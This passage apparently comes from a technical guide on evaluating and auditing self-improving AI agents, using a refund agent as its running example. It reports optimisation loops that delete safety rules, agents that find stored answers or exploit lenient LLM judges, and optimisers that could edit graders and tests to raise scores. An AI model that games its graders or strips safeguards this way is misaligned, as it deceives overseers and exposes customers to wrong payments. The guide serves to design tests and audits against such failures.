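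The shop could add a refund case whose stored answer cites clause R-7319, which doesn't exist. It should store the case in the same place and format as the real cases and leave it out of the pass rate. Software should check for an exact match, because a lenient LLM judge might pass the case by mistake.

A canary can reveal leaked answers even when nobody knows how the agent got them. It can't detect an agent that gains points by using phrases that the judge scores highly, and it may not catch one that copies only some answers. The main protection is therefore to keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and the canary helps check whether that works.

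### Replaying failures and successes

An edit should first be tested on the failures it was written to fix. *VERSE* (2026), which tests programs that edit the harnesses of coding agents, found that few draft edits fixed the failures they targeted.

The shop should then replay runs that used to pass. If an edit breaks 1% of them, a random sample of 300 will include at least one broken run 95% of the time. *GUARD* (2026) weighs these broken runs against the gains. If only a few cases break, it tries once to narrow the edit to the situations where it helps. It also keeps a list of rejected edits so the optimiser doesn't propose them again word for word.

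Liu and colleagues report that, on 236 test tasks in five fields, the original harness averaged 65.81% and GUARD's version averaged 66.46%. Releasing the best new candidate in every round without GUARD's check lowered the average to 56.11%. The check prevented a large loss, but GUARD's version was barely better than the original harness.

Changes that don't help can be very common. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and scored every rewrite on 600 held-out cases. The first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often helped, but after that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on the previous version.

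Comparing each candidate only with its predecessor can also let small losses accumulate unnoticed. If the test allows each release to lose one point, ten releases can lose ten points in total without any of them failing. Liu and colleagues therefore compare candidates with a fixed reference version.

### Safeguards that back each other up

Replay can miss the loss of a safeguard if another one still prevents the harm. Suppose the shop's instructions tell the agent to check that an order belongs to the customer, and to refund only the original payment method. If an edit deletes the first rule, the second still prevents a stranger from receiving the money, so every test may pass.

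In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) ran 411 optimisation loops. In most of them, the edit proposed in each round deleted one of four safety rules. In one setting, the agent's notes contained another user's password. A test that kept any edit after which the agent solved more tasks in a batch of 40 accepted 63% of deletions that left another working safeguard in place. It also accepted 36% of edits that did nothing, so chance explains much of the 63% rate. Five of six loops using this test ended without adequate protection, compared with none of six that required a statistically significant gain.

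A significance test doesn't protect a safety rule if the agent really completes more tasks without it. In a second setting, one safety rule lowered the agent's task success by about 15 points. All six loops with 20-task tests kept the rule, while all six with 40-task tests deleted it, because the larger test could detect the gain from doing so.

The missing rules mattered most when the model changed. When So and colleagues ran final versions that were still safe with the original model on a weaker one, those from the looser tests misused credentials in 30% of runs, compared with 0.4% for those from the significance test. The researchers deliberately introduced most of the deletions, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary optimisers remove safeguards. Still, the shop can easily put both payment rules in the payment tool's code, where the optimiser can't change them, and repeat its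 safety tests after every change of model.

### Why an unchanged agent gets different scores

A model usually chooses its words partly at random. Even with this randomness turned off, rounding and the way servers group requests can change a word, and one early difference can lead the agent to a different solution. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks in each of twelve configurations. Within a configuration, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

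In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), rerunning an unchanged coding agent reversed the result on a median of 13% of tasks. Replacing its harness also reversed 13%, and replacing the model reversed 26%.

If 13% of the shop's cases changed in this way, the difference between two runs of the same agent on 200 cases would have a standard deviation of √(0.13/200), or about 2.5 points. A gap of more than 5 points would then appear about one time in 20 even if the agent hadn't changed. Running each version four times on every case halves this noise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to measure their own run-to-run variation before they call a gain of two or three points an improvement. Small tests can detect only large effects. *Harness or Model?* (2026) planned two runs on each of 80 tasks and expected to detect a difference of about 12 points.

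### How a holdout set wears out

PROCTOR sets aside about a fifth of the cases as a holdout set before optimisation begins and keeps the split fixed for the whole run. The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher never receive the holdout cases. After each iteration, the Orchestrator records only the overall pass rate on these cases and warns if the training score rises but the holdout score doesn't.

Most of Wahi's holdout sets had only four to eight cases, too few to detect much except a severe drop in performance. On his largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 holdout cases. He thinks such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but a 10.5-point rise on 19 cases is a gain of only two cases. If two cases changed at random, both would improve a quarter of the time.

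A holdout set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody trains on it. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, distinguish three causes. Picking the best of several candidates favours a lucky one, and more rounds of testing bring more false alarms. Both would happen even if each round used new cases. The third cause is reuse of the same cases. The optimiser bases later edits on earlier results, so the agent gradually adapts to those cases.

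Hu and Tang found that when a loop reused 16 cases to choose its edits, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on unused cases. With 256 cases, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), the measured gain reached 24.44 points on 20 reused examples but was smaller on 100 separate test cases.

Keeping a test set out of the training data doesn't guarantee that improvements on it are real, because choosing versions by their score on the set also adapts them to it, as Hu and Tang's results show. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026), which describes a system for sorting documents, relies on this separation when it treats any improvement on its frozen test set as real.

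In Hu and Tang's full runs, stricter rules for accepting edits did not produce better agents than keeping whichever version scored higher. When they measured the gain by scoring the first and current instructions on 64 cases that had never been used, the average bias disappeared, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

Sun and colleagues keep a reused test set reliable for longer by telling the optimiser only which candidate won, if any, and never the scores or the failed cases. The possible histories of results can then be counted. With one candidate per round, for example, two accepted edits in ten rounds could have occurred in 45 ways. Their method, REUSE, divides a fixed risk of error among all possible histories, so an edit needs more evidence to be accepted as the search continues. With an overall risk of 5%, an edit in the first round needs at least 7 wins and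 no losses. In the eleventh round, after two accepted edits, it needs at least 21 wins and no losses.

REUSE accepted no false improvements in an experiment that tuned a data classifier rather than an agent, while up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other methods were false improvements. But the evaluation sets contained 2,000 or 10,000 examples. With 200 cases, the shop could accept only large improvements this way.

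It's more practical for the shop to use one set of cases to choose among edits and keep a second set sealed for the final test. Once someone has rejected a version because of the sealed set, or read the failures in it, that set has influenced the next version. The team should then move it to the replay cases and use simulated customers to build a new sealed set from the 200 runs the team labels each week. The team also needs new cases when the policy or the mix of requests changes. Reshuffling the old cases isn't enough, because the agent's instructions may already contain lessons from them. The team should run both the old and new versions of the agent on each new set, because it may be easier or harder than the last.

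### How much traffic an A/B test needs

Suppose the current version succeeds 71% of the time and the new one 73%. The shop wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of runs in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.71 and p₂ = 0.73, this gives about 7,900 runs in each arm. The shop has 10,000 requests a week, so the 15,800 runs for both arms take about eleven days. Detecting a gain of one percentage point would take about 32,000 runs in each arm, or more than six weeks.

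These figures assume the shop can measure success perfectly. Its judge makes mistakes, so a real gain of 2 points appears as 1.24. If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, the test needs about 19,300 runs in each arm, or 27 days. Labeling the original 15,800 runs by hand would take 79 weeks at 200 a week.

The shop should assign each customer to one version, so that a person who writes twice gets the same agent. It should also set the end date in advance, because someone who checks the result every day for eleven days and stops at the first significant difference has roughly a 20% chance of a false alarm. *PACE* (2026) offers a test that allows repeated checks, but it limits the risk of a false alarm for each decision, not across a long series of releases.

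### Why the outcome should differ from the optimised score

More traffic reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a grader's bias towards one version. In the earlier example, version B was worse than the current version, but the judge gave it 90% and the current version 84%. An A/B test scored by the same judge would need only about 490 runs in each arm, less than a day's traffic, to show B as better. The A/B test of the GPT-4o update, which relied partly on user ratings, had a similar weakness.

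The shop should therefore choose outcomes that the optimiser did not use. It could count how many customers write again about the same refund within two weeks, and how often staff overturn the agent's decision. It could also have reviewers label a random sample from each arm without knowing which version it came from. None of these measures is perfect, because some customers give up without complaining. Waiting two weeks for the last customers also extends an eleven-day test to 25 days. The judge's score is still useful for comparison, because if it rises along with repeat complaints, the new version may be exploiting the judge.

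### Staged release and rollback

Before starting the A/B test, the shop can give the new version to 5% of customers for a week, which covers about 500 requests. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 6 points. A fault that affects one request in 200 would occur two or three times, and the team might not notice it. This stage is meant to limit the damage from serious faults, so it also makes sense to cap the total refunds the new version can pay.

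If the version passes, the shop can split its traffic evenly for the A/B test and then release to everyone. Delaying the release for 5% of customers by another few weeks lets the shop compare the two groups to detect harm that appears late.

Going back to an old prompt is easy, as Wahi notes, but to roll back an agent, the team has to restore the model, instructions, tools and routing together. For example, if a new order tool no longer returns the old date field, the old instructions may fail. The provider must also still offer the old model. The team should practise the rollback before the release and decide in advance what triggers it, such as a single refund to the wrong account. The person on duty should be able to roll back without approval.

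A rollback protects only later customers. The shop has already paid out money, and some customers are still waiting for refunds that the agent announced but never issued. Every trace records the agent version that produced it, so the team can find the affected conversations, correct the payments and write to the customers.

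## Human audit of the loop

The tests before release rely on cases, labels and graders that the team chose. If the labels are wrong or a grader consistently misses some kind of failure, a bad version can pass every test. In an audit, people look for such errors by examining runs, graders and changes independently of the loop's scores.

### What people have to examine

The loop can't certify five things for itself:

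- A random sample of runs. Auditors read each conversation with the payment entries and look beyond the rubric, because a rubric written from the spring's failures has no item for a fault that first appeared in September.
- The graders and rubrics. The software around the judge matters as much as its instructions, as the empty rubric that won in one of Wahi's loops showed.
- The labels. Tracing 20 labels a month back to the reviewers' original notes could expose a conversion program that turns "breaks the rules" into "compliant".
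- Each accepted change. When Wahi's optimiser deleted correct rules about tax clauses, the scores favoured the edit, but a contract reviewer reading it would probably have objected. Nobody can read a change to a model's weights in this way, so auditors have to read the training examples and compare runs from before and after.
- The choice of what to optimise. The shop's pass rate covers only customers who contact the agent. If the agent is so tiresome that people stop claiming refunds, the pass rate may not fall. In *GrowLoop*, Lin and colleagues let a model revise the rubric, but people still supply new labelled examples when the aim changes.

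The auditors shouldn't be the people whose work the score measures. A small shop could ask someone from finance or customer service.

### Checking the graders after every update

Suppose an update raises the judged pass rate from 74% to 80%. The team corrects this figure for the judge's errors, using the sensitivity of 0.92 and the false-pass rate of 0.30 that it measured in September:

(0.80 − 0.30) / (0.92 − 0.30) = 0.81

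True success was 71% before the update, so this looks like a gain of 10 points. But if the new version's failures are more convincing and the false-pass rate has risen to 0.50, the calculation becomes

(0.80 − 0.50) / (0.92 − 0.50) = 0.71

and the agent hasn't improved at all. Grading more runs with the same judge can't settle which figure is right, but reading some of them can:

| | False-pass rate still 0.30 | False-pass rate now 0.50 |
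|---|---|---|
| True success | 81% | 71% |
| Gain from the update | 10 points | None |
| Good runs among 200 that the judge passed | About 185 | About 164 |

The count of 164 would vary by chance by about 11 either way, so 200 runs that the judge passed are enough to tell these two cases apart. Reviewing the 200 runs at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours.

A change to the judge also requires a new check. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared judges on 120 labelled runs from tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Adding the policy document to the prompt made no difference to a weaker judge, but it made the strongest one too strict and no better at telling good runs from bad. The shop attaches its refund policy to the judge's prompt, so moving to a stronger judge could lower the pass rate even if the agent stayed the same.

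If only the judge has changed, the shop can test the new one on stored runs that people have already labeled. Judging 400 runs would cost about $6 at the prices assumed earlier. If the agent has changed, people have to label new runs.

### How many runs to read

The judge's verdicts can make an audit more precise even though they are often wrong. Suppose the judged pass rate is still 74%, and auditors read 200 runs that the judge passed and 200 that it failed. They find 177 good runs in the first group and 43 in the second (figures invented). Weighting each group by its share of traffic, as with flagged runs, gives

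0.74 × 177/200 + 0.26 × 43/200 = 0.71

The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.74² × 0.885 × 0.115/200 + 0.26² × 0.215 × 0.785/200)

or about 3.6 points either way. The plain success rate in 400 runs drawn at random would have a margin of 4.4 points, and matching the 3.6 would take about 600 runs.

The advantage depends on how accurate the judge is. With a false-pass rate of 0.50 and a judged pass rate of 80%, the even split has a margin of 4.4 points, no better than the random draw. It's safer to divide the 400 runs in proportion to traffic. In the first case, that means 296 judge-passed runs and 104 judge-failed ones, with a margin of 3.4 points. In the second, it means 320 and 80, with a margin of 3.9 points. The even split is still useful when the team wants to know why the judge rejects good work, because it supplies more judge-failed runs to study, almost twice as many in the first case.

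### A schedule and its triggers

For the shop, a workable schedule might look like this:

| What people examine | When | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 random runs, with a second person reading 50 of them | Every week | 42 hours |
| Each change to the agent, its tools or its graders | Before release | About an hour per change |
| 400 runs of a new version, divided by the judge's verdicts | During its A/B test | 67 hours |
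| Rubrics, grader code and the history of 20 labels | Every month | A day |
| What the score should measure | Every quarter | Half a day |

This work takes about one and a half people with one release a month, and would take nearly three with a release every week. A team that can't staff that should release less often, because each unaudited version becomes the starting point for the next.

Some events call for a review outside the schedule:

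- The judged pass rate jumps. With 10,000 runs a week, chance seldom moves it by more than 1.2 points from one week to the next. The team should explain any larger rise, and a rise of 3 points should start a full review.
- A version gets a perfect score on a test suite or passes a canary case. Either may mean that the agent has found the stored answers.
- The score parts from complaints. If success had really risen from 71% to 81%, failures would have fallen by a third, so repeat complaints about refunds should fall noticeably too. If they don't, the judge may be passing more bad runs.
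- More runs escape grading, because they time out, end in a transfer or get the verdict "cannot tell".
- The provider replaces the judge's model, or the shop changes its refund policy.

During a review, the shop pauses new releases and first examines the runs that account for the change. If the pass rate has jumped, these are the kinds of runs that the judge used to fail and now passes.

### Whether a person should approve each change

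In OpenAI's worked example, a common starting point is for a developer to approve each change, and a team can automate more as it comes to trust its tests. Keeta keeps a person involved in each release. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* describes a company that also uses human reviewers and enforces some limits with ordinary code, such as when a conversation must go to a human agent.

A good argument for automation is that reading an edit seldom reveals what it will do. Wahi's language-model reviewer approved six edits that lowered the pass rate, and a person would also struggle to predict the effect of one new sentence in a prompt. Human review is also slow. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, so 67 hours of reading would span 13 releases.

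The argument against it is that the tests can contain the same mistakes as the score. Rerunning the cases would not have saved the tax rules, because the wrong label was part of the test. It also takes a long time to establish that a set of tests is reliable. If people find nothing wrong with 50 changes in a row, the true share of bad changes could still be almost 6%. At one change a week, checking 50 takes about a year, and by then the team may have replaced the optimiser or the tests.

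Both positions depend on what a human approval is worth.

### Reviewers who defer to machine verdicts

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how suggested labels affect human labelling, using 410 online workers. In the main experiment, five workers labelled each of 200 quotations from conversations about health and vaccination. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and were free to reject them. By majority vote, workers who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given. Workers who saw suggestions chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them.

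The researchers then used the workers' labels to grade GPT-4. The same GPT-4 answers had an F1 score (1 is a perfect match) of 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. A team that lets reviewers confirm its judge's verdicts would overestimate the judge in the same way.

All five workers backed 38% of GPT-4's suggested labels when these were already highlighted on screen, compared with only 8% without assistance. Two common checks on reviewers would not have revealed this influence. Workers failed 11.6% of the test questions with clear answers, and the suggestions made no significant difference to that rate. Measuring agreement between workers wouldn't reveal it either, because people who follow the same suggestions also agree with each other. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made workers more confident.

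The participants were online workers doing a task with several defensible answers. A refund specialist who can see the payment entries has better evidence for disagreeing, and the experiment doesn't show how often such a person would defer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier findings that people follow wrong automated advice and miss problems the software didn't flag. Asking people to decide before they see the advice reduces their reliance on it.

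The way an audit presents its cases may affect its result. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes a platform for analysing brain scans, reports an audit of a random 20% of its judges' verdicts. The researchers confirmed 261 of the 272 verdicts and differed from the other 11 by one step in severity. They made the random selection reproducible and published the full results, and other teams should do the same. But they checked each item against the recorded verdict, which may have biased them towards agreeing with it.

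*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports a blind audit with much worse results for the software. Two people judged 60 cases, of which an automated release check had passed 40 and failed 20. They agreed with the check 66.7% and 63.3% of the time, with kappas of 0.17 and 0. These figures imply that one person failed only 6 of the 20 cases the check had failed, and the other only 2. The check also covered routing and output formats, so some of the cases it failed may have had real faults that the people didn't consider. The two audits covered different systems, so blinding may explain only part of the difference in their results.

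Besides hiding the judge's verdicts from auditors, the shop can add a few runs with known, subtle faults to the approval queue, falsely mark each one "pass", and count how many the reviewers approve.

### More changes than people can read

Reviewers also need enough time. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the product. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of them and the company had reached its target:

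| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

(The first two rows are relative to early 2025.)

People continued to review carefully. If the shares apply to the same periods as the volumes, the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. Each reviewer handled twice as many reviews, and most of the extra ones were approvals without a comment, though some of those reviewers may have read the code and had nothing to add. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically.

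Supporters of automation can point out that the share of changes engineers later reversed stayed flat, and that AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. The data also come from a single company with generous budgets for AI tools.

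The company's target counted merged changes, which reflected the faster output but not the lighter review. A team running an improvement loop could easily make the same mistake by reporting the number of improvements released. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review.

### Models that help auditors read

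A language model can read a long trace in seconds and point an auditor to the relevant lines. It can also find problems that human annotators overlook. Lin and colleagues report that their judge did this, and the judge in *Eval-Pair Matrix* did too.

But an assistant can repeat a mistake made by the system it is supposed to check. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening can change a judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence itself. If the shop uses a second model in its audit, it should withhold the first judge's verdict from both that model and the human auditors.

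Agreement among several models can't replace the human sample. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three LLM judges and three people assess legal reasoning. On how comprehensive the answers were, agreement was 0.41 among the LLM judges and 0.09 among the people, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each judge's scores correlated weakly with the people's average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The people agreed so little that their average is a poor reference, so these numbers don't prove the judges wrong, but they do show that models can agree with each other for reasons that have little to do with human judgement.

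The form of the assistant's help also matters. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that explanations can make people more confident without improving their decisions. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If an assistant writes "the agent announced a refund in message 9, and the payment system shows none", the auditor can check that in a minute, but a paragraph arguing that the agent behaved reasonably can't be checked so quickly.

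The shop can combine these findings by having the auditor read the run and record a verdict first. The model then lists possible faults and their locations, and the auditor may revise the verdict but keeps both versions. If most revisions are right, the help is worth keeping. None of these works measures whether such help lets auditors find more faults per hour.

### Which changes can go through unaided

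The evidence doesn't support requiring a person to approve every change. Someone who approves forty edits a day while seeing the automated grader's verdict adds little protection, and the approval makes the process look safer than it is. Removing people altogether is worse, because nothing else in the loop can detect a wrong label or a wrong goal.

Whether a change needs human approval should depend on what it can damage. The shop could automatically merge an edit to the agent's wording if it passes the fixed checks, the replay and the holdout tests, and can be undone within minutes. A person should approve any change that affects payments, permissions, safety rules, model weights or the handling of personal data.

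People should also approve every change to the graders, labels and tests. An optimiser that can edit these can raise the score without changing the agent, and the safety of the automatic route depends on the tests.

Automatic merging frees time to examine fewer changes more closely. Each month, auditors could pick ten automatically merged edits at random and examine each in depth, including runs from before and after the edit. If they find one that a person should have stopped, the shop requires manual approval for that kind of edit again until it has fixed the test that let the bad edit through.

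### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will legally require parts of this audit for some agents. Its strictest operating rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education or access to essential services. An ordinary refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, but a company that used the same kind of loop to improve an agent that screens job applicants would probably have to comply with three relevant articles of the Act.

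Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which Schroeder and colleagues measured. Approvals from a person who lacks the time or information to disagree would be weak evidence of compliance.

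Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence future inputs. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, a commentary in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the example of a screening tool that learns only from the candidates it advanced. If the tool wrongly rejects a group of good applicants, it gets no outcome data that would correct the error. People could supply some of the missing evidence by assessing a random sample of rejected applications. It is less clear whether "continue to learn" covers a system whose prompts a team rewrites between releases, but the same bias can arise there.

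Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release. They must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Recital 155* page explains that this also helps providers deal more quickly with risks from systems that keep learning. Regular audits of live runs would be a natural part of this monitoring.

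The dates changed in July 2026, when an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas of use, including employment. The earlier date was 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, a year later than before.

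Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 14 and 15. Article 72 is in a different chapter, so its date may not have moved. The monitoring it requires checks compliance with the postponed rules, so it probably has little effect before they apply, but a provider should confirm this with a lawyer.

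The postponement doesn't extend to data protection. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation in place, apart from a few provisions. That regulation already applies to the customer conversations auditors read.
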